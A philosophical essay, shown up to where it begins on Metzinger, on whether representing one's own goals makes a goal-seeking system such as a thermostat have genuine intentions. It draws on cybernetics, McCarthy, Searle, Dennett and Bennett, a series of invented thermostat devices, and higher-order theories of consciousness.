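# Self-models, higher-order representation and genuine intention

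## What the question asks

An intention is the state of an agent who does something, or plans to do it, on purpose. Someone who keeps a room at 20 degrees by switching a heater on and off intends to keep it at that temperature. A thermostat can do the same thing, yet few people would say it intends anything. Unlike the thermostat, the person feels the cold and could settle for 18 degrees if the gas bill were high. She can also recognise that she is trying to keep the room warm, whereas nothing inside an ordinary thermostat represents what the thermostat is doing. According to one proposal, this last difference is the one that matters, because a goal becomes an intention when the system that has the goal also represents itself as having it.

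The proposal is hard to assess as it stands, because "intention" and "represents itself" each cover several different things.

### Goals and negative feedback

Behaviour is goal-directed when it varies with circumstances so as to bring about or maintain a particular outcome. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gave the first modern statement of this idea. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between a current state and a goal.

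The thermostat works by negative feedback. If *r* is its setting and *T* is the temperature of the room, the error is *e* = *r* − *T*. With the setting at 20 degrees and the room at 17, the error is 3 and the heater runs. The error shrinks as the room warms, and the heater stops when the error reaches zero. If somebody opens a window, *T* falls, *e* grows and the heater runs for longer, although the device has no information about windows. Positive feedback would instead increase the error, driving a room at 21 degrees to 22 and beyond.

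This lets Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguish machines that have a purpose from those that merely serve one. A clock runs in an orderly way but moves toward no final condition. A gun can be used for a definite purpose, but hitting the target is not part of how it works. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because signals from the target correct its course. The researchers call such machines "intrinsically purposeful". They apply the same analysis to people. A machine that corrects too strongly will overshoot, correct back, overshoot further and miss. Similarly, when a patient with damage to the cerebellum is asked to carry a glass of water to the mouth, the glass swings more and more widely until the water spills.

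The essay takes the concept of purpose from "the awareness of 'voluntary activity'", but awareness plays no part in its definition of purpose. It points out that a person who decides to drink selects a purpose and not a set of muscle contractions, whereas an experimenter who stimulates the motor cortex sets off the contractions without any purpose. Yet the definition considers only what goes into an object and what comes out, and deliberately leaves out its inner organisation. By that definition the thermostat is as purposeful as the person, provided the heater counts as part of the device, since the essay calls behaviour active only when the object supplies the energy itself. So if the person has intentions and the thermostat has none, goal-directedness cannot explain the difference.

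Another candidate, besides self-representation, is the ability to foresee the outcomes of one's actions. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) locates the essence of agency in the ability to make counterfactual models of these outcomes, that is, to work out what would happen if one did this or that. A person can foresee that opening the window would cool the room, which a thermostat cannot do. Such a model need not include any representation of the modeller's own mental states. Agency may also be a wider notion than intention. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, warns that taking human intentional action as the paradigm makes more elementary forms of agency hard to describe, and she treats them separately.

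### Three senses of "intentionality"

In philosophy, "intentionality" is a technical word for aboutness, the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, note that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for aiming or pointing. Franz Brentano revived it in the nineteenth century, claiming that aboutness distinguishes the mental from the physical. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives everyday examples: a name is about its bearer, the lines on a map are about streets, and the needle of a fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank. A name can also be about something that does not exist, as "Zeus" is, because it purports to name somebody.

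An intention to heat the room is about heating the room. Beliefs and fears are also about things, and Speaks insists that intentions are no more essential to aboutness than they are. The technical word for aboutness, "intentionality", is easy to confuse with "intention" because the two words are related. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) capitalized the technical word to distinguish it from what somebody intends to do.

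Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) opens with three forms of intention in the ordinary sense: the expression of an intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention in acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) illustrates them with a writer who intends to finish the entry by the end of the month, is typing the words intentionally, and is typing them in order to write an introductory sentence. Most philosophers of action now treat intention as a mental state that explains the other forms, largely because a person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book. Some followers of Anscombe disagree and hold that a person who intends to do something has already begun doing it. This matters for the proposal about self-representation, because if there is no separate inner state of intending, a person who represents her intention is representing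 an action in progress.

A conscious intention is an intention that its owner is aware of having in the ordinary way, without having to work it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* illustrates the difference with a patient who concludes, from a session with a psychiatrist, that he has an unconscious desire to kill his boss. He now knows about the desire, but only by inference, and it may still not feel like a conscious one.

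A drive home can illustrate the difference between the three senses. The needle of the fuel gauge is about the petrol, but nobody thinks the needle intends anything. The driver, deep in conversation, indicates and takes her usual exit on purpose, though a minute later she realises she has no memory of the last few miles. Then she sees the needle and thinks, "I'll stop at the next garage", which is an intention she is aware of having. The second case shows what an intention without awareness would look like, but it is open to challenge, because she may have been aware of her intention at the time and forgotten it at once. Philosophers have raised the same doubt about what such a driver sees.

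### Original and derived aboutness

Derived aboutness is aboutness that a thing gets from its users or interpreters. On the usual account, the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about him use the marks to communicate. Original aboutness is aboutness that a state has in its own right. The standard example is a belief, such as my belief that the room is cold, which is about the room whether or not anyone interprets it.

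Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the contrast with a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine enters a certain physical state, which its owners can read as "genuine US quarter". Suppose the machine is shipped to Panama, where for some years the quarter-balboa was made from the same metal stock as the quarter, with the same weight and dimensions. The machine enters the same state as before, but the state now signals a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug. Only the purposes of the people around the machine have changed, so the case looks like a textbook example of derived aboutness.

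One approach, which the same essay calls promising, denies that even human mental states have original aboutness. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies to Dennett's later arguments for this view and concludes that they fail for the contents of thoughts. The same issue arises for a thermostat. Its dial setting is about 20 degrees, but perhaps only in the way that the drinks machine's state is about quarters. If so, it is natural to ask whether adding self-representation would make the aboutness the device's own.

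### Ways of representing oneself

A first-order state represents the world or the body, or a target condition for either. Examples are seeing that the window is open and wanting the room to be at 20 degrees. A higher-order state represents another mental state of the same system, as when someone notices that she wants the room warmer. Higher-order theories of consciousness start from the principle that a conscious mental state is one whose subject is aware of being in it.

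A self-representing state is a single state that represents both something else and itself. Sentences can do this ("This sentence and the next one are in English"), and on some theories a conscious feeling of cold is partly about the cold and partly about itself.

A self-model is a structure inside a system that represents the system and that the system can use. Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, argue that a rat's mental map is of no use for planning a route unless it marks where the rat is now. This map represents only the rat's position. A self-model may likewise represent only a body, in which case it includes no higher-order state. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger uses the term more ambitiously, in a "self-model theory of subjectivity" meant to explain the experience of being a self. Much confusion about machines that "model themselves"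 comes from conflating these two uses.

Finally, a system may represent a thing that happens to be itself without representing it *as* itself. Brinck and Gärdenfors give the example of Liz Taylor, who has a dental appointment at noon on the first of April. To keep it, she must know that Liz Taylor has the appointment, that she herself is Liz Taylor, and that today is the first. Representing something as oneself is first-person representation, and without it nobody would set off for the dentist.

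### Six claims

The necessity claim is that no system has genuine intentions unless it represents its own goal-directed states. The sufficiency claim is that a goal-directed system has genuine intentions once it represents those states. "Genuine" rules out cases in which talk of intention is only a manner of speaking, as when a driver complains that the car doesn't want to start. Speaks similarly splits Brentano's thesis into two claims, that every mental state is about something and that whatever is about something is mental. A fuel gauge is an obvious threat to the second claim but not to the first.

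People who defend or attack the proposal do not always mean intention in the ordinary sense. Each of the two claims can be made about any of the three senses, which gives six claims.

| Sense | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Aboutness | No state of a system is about anything in its own right unless the system represents its own goal-directed states. | Once a goal-directed system represents its goal-directed states, they are about something in their own right. |
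| Intention | No system does or plans anything on purpose unless it represents its own goal-directed states. | Once a goal-directed system represents its goal-directed states, it does or plans things on purpose. |
| Conscious intention | No system is aware of its intentions unless it represents its own goal-directed states. | Once a goal-directed system represents its goal-directed states, it has intentions of which it is aware. |

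These claims need separate verdicts. The words "in its own right" matter in the first row because without them the fuel gauge would refute the necessity claim, and the sufficiency claim would be trivial, since anything that represents its own states has at least one state that is about something. The necessity claim in the last row nearly follows from the meaning of the words, provided that being aware of a state requires representing it. Philosophers who explain consciousness through first-order states alone would object to the definition, because they hold that a state is conscious when it is available to the processes that guide thought and action, whether or not its owner is aware of it. The thermostat belongs in the middle row, which the definitions do not settle.

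Brinck and Gärdenfors's theory fits more than one row. They call a subject intentional if we can predict and explain its behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and they distinguish several levels of intentionality. The lowest requires only having representations. The intermediate level requires a connected set of representations of things that need not be present, together with a sense of one's own place among them. "Full-blown" intentionality also requires a view of oneself that is detached from the present situation, as when someone who expects to lose her job considers what she would do. On their account, then, whether self-representation is necessary depends on the level of intentionality in question. Even the highest level requires only a representation of oneself, which is less specific than a representation of one's own goal-directed states. They come closest to requiring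 the latter when they appeal to representations of one's future desires to explain planning for tomorrow's hunger.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

In a thought experiment, we test a definition by describing a case and asking whether the word applies, but this cannot show whether any such case exists. A dissociation, a case in which one capacity is present and another absent, can refute the claim that the first requires the second. The patient D.F., discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, performs at chance when asked to identify the orientation of a slot but posts a letter through a similar slot almost normally, so that kind of visual control does not require the ability to report what guides it. This does not show that the reverse is true, and the inference depends on the missing capacity being absent, not merely unreported. Patients, animals, infants and brain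 experiments can all supply dissociations. Experiments on healthy people more often measure the sense of agency, the experience or judgement that one is the author of an action. Haggard (2026), in *Sense of Agency*, uses the term only for the experience and separates it from the facts about who did what, so these experiments provide direct evidence about conscious intention and only indirect evidence about intention. Building a system can test whether self-representation is sufficient for intention, since its makers can add self-representation to a goal-seeking device and see what else, if anything, comes with it. They still need some mark of intention other than the self-representation they added, or the result will only reflect what they assumed.

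## Thermostats and other simple goal-seeking devices

The best-known dispute about thermostats is about belief, but it also bears on intention, because each side had to explain when describing a machine as having beliefs and goals is more than figurative. Their answers give us criteria for judging a device beyond whether it represents itself.

### When to credit a machine with beliefs

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat off one degree above its setting, turns it on one degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribes three possible beliefs to the thermostat, one for each of its states (the room is too cold, too hot or OK), and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribes no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs.

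McCarthy concedes that we can understand a thermostat perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to it, and that he does so partly to provoke people who find such talk sloppy. His rule is that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. For example, when the upstairs of his house became too hot, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was cold. He found that neither was mistaken, and that a controller had tried to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck.

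To make the rule more exact, McCarthy writes *B*(*s*, *p*) for the statement that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. For the thermostat, *B* is just a list that pairs each state with a sentence. He thinks that no single definition of this form could cover every machine in every environment. He therefore moves up a level and introduces a second predicate, β, which is true of *B* when *B* is a good account of what the machine believes. A good account meets these conditions as far as possible:

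- The beliefs include some of the obvious consequences of other beliefs.
- They change in a reasonable way, with new ones following from old ones or arriving through observation or communication.
- They are consistent.
- The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals.
- If the machine makes assertions, it believes them, unless lying would serve one of its goals.
- Sometimes the account includes introspective beliefs, such as a belief that it does not know how to fly to Boston.
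- The account ascribes no more beliefs than it needs to explain the machine's behaviour and internal changes.

The thermostat meets the conditions for ascribing beliefs fairly well, since its beliefs are consistent, come from observation and lead to action that serves its goal. The last condition rules out ascribing beliefs to stones. Complexity alone doesn't justify ascribing beliefs. McCarthy finds it hard to ascribe them to a car, which is far more complicated than a thermostat.

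Introspective beliefs are optional on this list. McCarthy remarks that machines built so far "rarely have beliefs about beliefs", but he treats this as a limit on what they can do, because a program will need such beliefs to reason about what it doesn't know and where to find out. He doesn't suggest that a machine without them has no real beliefs or goals.

He is tempted to say that a machine intends an action when it believes that it will perform the action and that it could do otherwise. He proposes this as one axiom among others rather than as a definition, so a machine might have intentions without meeting this condition. The ordinary thermostat, which has beliefs and a goal on his account, doesn't meet it because it has no representation of its own future action. The condition is close to the proposal about self-representation, but it requires a belief about what one will do rather than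 about one's goals.

### Beliefs and useful descriptions

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, quotes McCarthy's claim that thermostats can be said to have beliefs as a warning of where research on artificial intelligence could end up. For the "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs, he argues, those beliefs would need conditions under which they were true, and it would have to be possible for them to be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious. He thinks the thermostat is not even a candidate. He holds that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. Even if thermostats did have beliefs, he adds, we would still want to know what distinguishes minds from thermostats, and the theory couldn't explain that.

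Searle says that he asserts this starting point without argument. He explains that we find it natural to say, for example, that an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools are extensions of our purposes, though the purposes are ours and not the door's.

In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replies that Searle misread him as saying that telephones and light switches have beliefs too. McCarthy ascribes beliefs only to systems that are best described that way, which sometimes include thermostats. If you tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child learns how the thermostat will behave. McCarthy (1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left on a cold window sill will "think" the entire room is cold. He also compares the thermostat's beliefs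 to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody would have invented a number system just to count sets with one member or none, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be worse.

McCarthy is right about the telephone, but his reply is weaker on the thermostat, because Searle can accept that the child's lesson is useful and still insist that it is a metaphor. Their underlying disagreement is about whether being useful enough makes a description true.

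Dennett thinks a simple device such as a thermostat can have beliefs and desires, provided that describing it that way is useful enough. His "intentional stance" is a strategy for predicting what something will do. We treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In *True Believers* (1981), he argues that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. The strategy gains us nothing with a lectern, because we can already predict that it will stay where it is without saying that it wants to.

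The thermostat is near the bottom of Dennett's scale because so little ties its states to temperature. The same mechanism, attached to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett imagines giving it an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold the room is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. Each addition makes the mechanism harder to reuse, until in practice only one interpretation of its states fits. There is no particular moment at which it begins to have real beliefs about heat. In a letter to Dennett, McCarthy (1986) reaches a similar conclusion from cryptography. A fairly long coded message almost never has two solutions that both make sense, and he expects that a reasonably elaborate robot would likewise have only one interpretation in terms of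 beliefs and goals.

All of Dennett's additions connect the thermostat more closely to the world outside. None of them gives it a representation of its own goals.

### One mechanism or many

Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, agrees with Dennett that we can learn something by treating a thermostat as an agent, but thinks something is wrong with doing so. We could say that a thermostat does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, or that its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 and opens when it rises to 70. One mechanism explains everything in the second description, so we don't need to mention a goal. Bennett argues that in such cases the physical account should prevail, and that the account in terms of wants and thoughts is both unnecessary and false.

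He generalises this into what he calls the unity condition. A system has genuine wants and thoughts only if some class of its behaviour can be explained by a single account of the form "it did this because it thought this was the way to get G", and no single mechanistic generalisation covers that class. Suppose an animal finds food by running, digging, climbing and keeping still, prompted by many different sights, smells and sounds. Physiology can explain each episode separately, but all the episodes have in common is that the animal had evidence that some movement would get it food, and made that movement. So we can predict that it will go after a rabbit even when we don't know which movements it will make.

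A chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue looks as if it wants the fly. Bennett expects that if we found that the fly's position controls the tongue through one simple mechanism, we would respond, "Oh, so that's all it was!", and he takes this response as evidence for his condition. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still want them. Bennett answers that the creature satisfies his condition if many different clues set off the same movement. If one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, he sees no strong intuition that the creature has wants. He also insists that the condition depends on whether a single mechanism exists, not on whether anybody has discovered it. A system can meet the condition to a greater or lesser degree, since it may use two mechanisms or thousands.

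McCarthy has a possible answer, because he points out that the same three beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature in quite different ways. Ascribing the beliefs therefore captures something that no single physical description of thermostats does. But Bennett's condition applies to one system at a time. The thermostat on my wall uses only one mechanism, and it seems odd that it should acquire wants because another factory builds thermostats differently.

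### Five devices

None of these tests was designed for the proposal that self-representation turns a goal into an intention. The following series of devices, invented for this report, adds self-representation to a thermostat a little at a time.

Device A switches a heater on when the room falls below 19 degrees Celsius and off when it rises above 21.

Device B does the same, but it also has a memory cell that holds 1 while the device is heating and 0 otherwise, and nothing reads the cell.

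Device C does read the cell, and uses it with the current temperature to predict how warm the room should be in ten minutes. Ten minutes later, it subtracts this prediction from the thermometer's reading. If the heater has been on and the room is no warmer, C shuts the heater down and lights a warning lamp. C would have detected McCarthy's stuck valve, because the rooms would have kept warming when they should have been cooling.

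Device D also has a table that lists its target of 20 degrees, its two switching points and whether it is heating. It uses the table to display what it will do next, but the table has no effect on the heater. For example, if the room is at 19.6 degrees and cooling by 0.2 degrees every ten minutes, the display shows that heating will start in thirty minutes.

Device E uses the table to change its own target. It has a fuel gauge and an outdoor thermometer, and its table records that each degree of difference between the target and the outdoor temperature requires half an hour of heating per night. When it is 0 degrees outside, E calculates that a target of 20 would require ten hours of heating. It has fuel for only nine, so it lowers the target to 18, as the person with the high gas bill might.

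According to the sufficiency claim, a device has genuine intentions if the answer in the second column below is yes. The other columns give the results of the four writers' tests. The verdicts are extrapolations.

| Device | Does it represent its own goal-directed states? | McCarthy | Searle | Dennett | Bennett |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Three beliefs and a goal | No beliefs or goals | A minimal case | One mechanism, so no wants |
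| B | Yes, if a record that nothing reads can represent | Perhaps also a belief that the heat is on | As for A | As for A | As for A |
| C | Yes, if a record of whether it is heating is enough | Also beliefs about what heating will do | As for A | Slightly richer than A | Still very few mechanisms |
| D | Yes | Also beliefs about its goal and its next action | As for A | Richer, since it can answer a question | As for C |
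| E | Yes | Probably meets his tentative test for intention | As for A | The richest of the five | A doubtful case at best |

Self-representation makes much difference only in McCarthy's column. His last condition is to ascribe the fewest beliefs that explain a machine's behaviour and internal changes. Changes in B's memory cell are internal changes, so there is some reason to ascribe to B a belief that A lacks, even though B does not use it. D's forecasts are beliefs about what it will do. E goes further by comparing heating to 20 degrees with heating to 18, which is close to believing that it could do otherwise.

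Searle would reject the whole series. In the main argument of his paper, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His answers could fool a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, or for aboutness generally. On this view, D's announcement is about the heating only for whoever reads the display. Searle allows that a machine could have intentions, but it would need causal powers equivalent to those of a brain, and adding a table to a thermostat doesn't supply them.

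Dennett and Bennett focus on the range of behaviour that a goal helps us to understand. D's display gives us something new to predict, but it doesn't help D warm the room. E can respond to the cold in two ways, by running the heater or lowering its target temperature, and it uses three measurements instead of one. Its range of behaviour is still much narrower than that of an animal that will find some way to catch the rabbit.

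### A record that does nothing

Device B is a problem for the sufficiency claim as it stands. B behaves exactly as A does in every situation, and would still do so without its memory cell. If A has no intentions, the claim implies that B gains one from a component that has no effect on its behavior. But on the usual view, intentions are states that explain what people do, and this one would explain none of B's behavior. Saying that A also has intentions would avoid this problem, but it would mean giving up the necessity claim, because A does not represent its own states.

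A defender might object that B's cell records that the heater is running, which is not a fact about a goal. We can fix that by adding another cell labelled "target" that contains the number 20. If nothing reads this cell either, B still behaves the same as A.

A more promising reply is to deny that the cell represents anything. On some theories, including teleological theories of content, what a state represents depends on what other parts of the system use it for. Nothing uses B's cell, so on these theories it doesn't represent that B is heating, and B is no counterexample. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The claim now requires both that a system contain a record that matches its own state and that something in the system use that record. We then have to say what kind of use is needed.

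### Putting the self-model to use

The usual answer is that the system must use its self-model to control what it does. This excludes B but admits C, or something very like it. Many old household thermostats contain a small resistor that warms the temperature sensor while the heating is on, so that the heating stops slightly early and the room doesn't overshoot the set temperature. The resistor's warmth depends on whether the device is heating, and it affects when the heating stops. If that warmth counts as a self-model that the device uses to control itself, the revised claim is hardly more demanding than the original. The claim must therefore require the system to represent its goals, not only whether its equipment is running.

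D has such a representation, but it doesn't use it to control the heater. If a fault changed the lower switching point in D's table from 19 to 18, D would still switch on at 19, and its display would be wrong. D is like a man who has learned to tell when he is about to sneeze. He may predict his sneezes very well, but he doesn't intend them. The repaired claim seems to give the right answer here, even though D can report much more about itself than C can. This suggests that a system's accurate reports about itself are not enough to show that it has intentions.

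E is the better test because it sets its target by consulting its table, so a fault in the table would change what E does. The case for saying that the table represents the device *as itself* is also stronger for E than for D. D's table could describe an identical thermostat next door, and D would still produce the same display. E, by contrast, changes its own target when its table shows that the fuel will run out.

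E also has to treat its forecasts as conditional. McCarthy points out that a program able to predict its own actions faster than it carried them out could refuse to do what it had predicted. E does something similar when it predicts that it will heat for ten hours and, as a result, doesn't. To avoid contradicting itself, it must take the forecast to mean that it would heat for ten hours *if* it kept its target at 20. This is a very simple example of the counterfactual modelling that *Agency as a functional kind* takes to be the essence of agency. It also resembles what people do when they decide against something because they foresee the result.

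One reason to doubt that E intends to save fuel is that a device with no self-model could behave the same way. Suppose somebody wires the fuel gauge and outdoor thermometer to an ordinary thermostat so that the target is always the lower of 20 and the outdoor temperature plus twice the hours of fuel remaining. With 0 degrees outside and nine hours of fuel, this also gives 18. The rewired thermostat will set the same target as E on every night of the year, so if E has an intention that the rewired thermostat lacks, the difference can't be in how they control the heating. Someone who thinks E has an intention can accept this, because it may matter how a system arrives at its behaviour, just as working out the answer to a sum is different from copying it. But it would be surprising if whether a device is an agent depended on whether its calculation passes through a table.

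Another doubt is that E can change its target but not the rule it uses to do so. It adjusts the target in response to predicted fuel use, much as an ordinary thermostat adjusts the heating in response to temperature. I don't think this is decisive, since we could add a device to adjust that rule, and a second to adjust the first device's rule, and people presumably can't revise all of their goals either.

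Suppose E could also close the shutters, order fuel, or ask the occupants to put on a jumper, and chose among these by consulting its self-model. Most people would find this version a better candidate for genuine intention. But the additions also give it many ways of reaching one goal, which Bennett asks for, and many connections with the world, which Dennett asks for. To find out whether the self-model contributes anything, we would have to compare this version with a system that is just as versatile but has no self-model. Bennett's food-seeking animal may be such a system, and he credits it with wants and thoughts without asking whether it represents them. Somebody who holds the necessity claim would reply that the animal pursues food but doesn't intend to get it, and the thermostat examples can't settle that dispute.

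The repaired sufficiency claim therefore implies that E has intentions. Anyone who finds that absurd needs to add a further condition, and then has to show that the self-model makes the difference rather than the added condition.

### Trusting intuitions about devices

Much of this depends on what seems absurd, and there are good reasons to be wary of such impressions. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a part that opens and closes like a door. They asked 34 viewers to write down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others described the actions of people, and one wrote about a man who had planned to meet a girl, who then arrived with another man. The shapes had no goals,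 even in the sense in which a thermostat has one. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have found no negative feedback in them, since the film would have run the same way whatever happened around it.

This shows how little it takes to make people talk of intentions. Presumably none of the viewers would have said, if asked, that a triangle can want something, so the study is better evidence of how movement strikes us than of our considered judgements. We should still be suspicious of any impression that E wants to save fuel, especially as the description of E is full of phrases like "works out" and "lowers its standards". Describing E as a circuit that multiplies two voltages would give a different impression.

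Appearances can mislead in the other direction too. Searle calls the thermostat a "hunk of metal", which encourages us to judge it by what it is made of and how little it moves. He says that we readily ascribe mental states to dogs and monkeys partly because we can see they have eyes, noses and skin like ours. He also admits that we could not resist ascribing mental states to a robot that behaved just like a person, but he expects us to stop once we learned that it was running a program. Bennett expects much the same of people who learn how the chameleon's tongue works. These reactions take account of more information than the first impression did, but learning how something works can also make its goals harder to see. For example, a complete description of the nerve cells of a person reaching for a glass of water would not include their desire for a drink.

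Some of the arguments about these devices depend on such impressions more than others. In the argument about B, we compare two devices that look and behave alike, so any bias toward or against machines should affect both equally. We can't rely on such a comparison for E. The rewired thermostat behaves the same way as E, but people who disagree about whether E has intentions also disagree about whether the inner difference between the two devices matters.

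## Higher-order and self-representational theories of consciousness

While telling a friend about her holiday, a woman reaches around the milk jug, picks up her cup and brings it to her mouth without noticing what her hand is doing. The movement is goal-directed, since her hand would have taken another path if the jug had stood elsewhere. Suppose it is also intentional, but she is unaware of her intention to drink. Higher-order theories of consciousness try to explain what would make this intention conscious. According to nearly all of them, something in her must represent it.

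### The transitivity principle

These theories start from the idea that a mental state is conscious only if its owner is somehow aware of having it, which is known as the transitivity principle. The principle is hard to deny, because nobody would call the woman's intention conscious if she were wholly unaware of it. It isn't circular, because "conscious" has two meanings here. To say that a mouse is conscious *of* a cat means only that it perceives the cat, while a conscious intention is one that somebody is conscious of having. The philosopher David Rosenthal, in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* (2026), treats the principle as a common-sense way of specifying what a theory has to explain, not as part of any theory. He notes that until the late nineteenth century most philosophers assumed that all mental states were conscious, so they saw nothing further to explain.

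The philosopher William Lycan once argued from this principle to higher-order representation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his argument in five steps, which are roughly these:

1. Anyone who has a conscious state is aware of that state.
2. The word "of" here expresses aboutness: the awareness is about the state.
3. One state is about something only if it represents that thing.
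4. So awareness of a mental state is a representation of that state.
5. So a conscious state is one that another of the subject's mental states represents.

The earlier steps don't justify the word "another" in the last step, because a state that represented itself would satisfy them too. Lycan later gave up the argument for a different reason. He and Sauret now think that we become aware of our mental states by attending to them, and that attention selects a state without representing it. If they are right, the woman could become aware of her intention without any higher-order state. That would undermine even the claim that *conscious* intention requires self-representation, which seemed almost true by definition. Rocco Gennaro, who defends a version of higher-order theory, replies that awareness without representation is more puzzling than what it is supposed to explain.

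### What must be added to the intention

David Armstrong compared awareness of one's mental states to perception, as did Lycan before he changed his mind. When someone looks at a red rose, her visual system represents the colour, and an internal scanner then represents her experience, with a content like *seems red*. On this inner-sense theory, a woman reaching for a cup already has a state that guides her hand. To be aware of that state, she also needs a scanner to detect it and produce a perception of it.

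One objection is that inner sense, unlike sight and hearing, doesn't seem to have any feel of its own. If you concentrate on your experience of the rose, you notice only more about the rose. Defenders can answer that we would feel the scanner's output only if a further scanner detected it. Peter Carruthers objected that to represent a visual experience in all its detail, the scanner would have to be almost as complex as the visual system, and it is hard to see why such a scanner would have evolved. This is less of a problem for the intention to drink, which contains far less detail than a view of a garden.

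Rosenthal replaces the scanner with a thought. On his theory, the woman's intention becomes conscious when she has a further thought, "I intend to drink from this cup". She must think of herself *as* herself, just as Liz Taylor must know that she herself has the dental appointment. The thought also must not come from conscious inference. If she sees the cup in her hand and concludes that she must have meant to drink, she has learned about her intention the way a patient might learn about an unconscious desire from a psychiatrist.

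But Rosenthal allows unconscious inference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man unconsciously registers the spring in his step and the smile on his face, and comes to think that he is cheerful. Rosenthal would count the man's cheerfulness as conscious. Similarly, the woman might unconsciously register the movement of her arm and come to think that she intends to drink. Her awareness of the intention would then seem immediate to her but depend partly on interpreting her own behaviour. Other defenders of higher-order thoughts can reject this part of Rosenthal's view.

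The added thought is usually unconscious. If it had to be conscious, it would need another thought to make it so, and that thought would need yet another, without end. Rosenthal therefore distinguishes three stages. At first the woman reaches for the cup with no thought about her intention. Then she has an unconscious thought about it, so she knows what she is doing although her attention is on the cup. Finally, a third-order thought makes that thought conscious, and she notices that she wants her tea. Rosenthal uses this series to argue for his theory, since most people would accept his description of the first and last stages, and an unconscious thought is a natural candidate for what lies between them.

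Carruthers objected that this would require too many thoughts. Someone looking down on a city from a tower can consciously see trees, roads, cars and people all at once, and it seems wasteful for her brain to produce a thought about every detail. He proposed that a state is conscious if it is *available* to cause such a thought, whether or not it does so. To be conscious, the woman's intention would have to enter a short-term memory store that is available to the system she uses for thinking about minds. Suppose she could have answered "Getting my tea" at any moment if her friend had asked what she was doing. If the store held her intention throughout, then the intention was conscious throughout on Carruthers's view, while on Rosenthal's it became conscious only when she had a thought about it.

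We can't determine by introspection whether a conscious state requires an actual higher-order thought or only a disposition to have one, because, as Rosenthal points out, an unconscious thought and a mere disposition would seem the same to the person who had them. He objects that being disposed to think about something doesn't make anyone aware of it. A possible reply is that we can know something without ever having thought about it, as most of us know that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. Carruthers also proposed that availability to higher-order thought makes a difference because what a state represents depends partly on the systems that use it. The same idea was used earlier to defend the sufficiency claim against the example of a thermostat with an unread memory cell. On his account, once a system that thinks about experiences can use a perception of green, the perception represents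 both *green* and *seems green*. Carruthers has since abandoned higher-order theories and now explains consciousness through first-order states.

In Uriah Kriegel's theory, a conscious state represents itself, so it doesn't need a separate higher-order state. A conscious desire for a beer is about both the beer and itself. The woman's intention would therefore have to become partly about itself. Kriegel thinks such a state has two parts, which a real psychological process must integrate so that together they have effects they wouldn't have separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a comparison with the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. A viewer may at first see only curved lines, but when she applies the concept *rabbit*, she sees a front and a back. Perhaps applying the concept *intending* to a goal could similarly change the goal state itself.

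Rosenthal sees little difference between this and two separate states, since the awareness remains distinct from what it is about. Kriegel also holds that anyone who is conscious of something is faintly aware of herself, at the edge of her attention. Gennaro doubts that this is true of someone absorbed in a film or in assembling a bookcase. Such disagreements are hard to settle because each side relies on its own description of experience.

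Richard Brown departs further from the original idea by attributing the conscious experience to the higher-order representation, whether or not the state it represents exists. In the other theories, the woman's intention becomes conscious when she becomes aware of it. For Brown, what it is like for her to intend to drink depends only on a further state that represents her as intending to. Rosenthal thinks Brown has confused a conscious state with something necessary for it to be conscious. He argues that there is rarely anything it is like to have a higher-order state, because such states are almost never conscious themselves.

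### Representing oneself as directed at a goal

Most of these accounts were designed to explain experiences such as seeing red or feeling pain. Thomas Metzinger's self-model theory is closer to our question, because it includes a model of the relation between a person and her goal.

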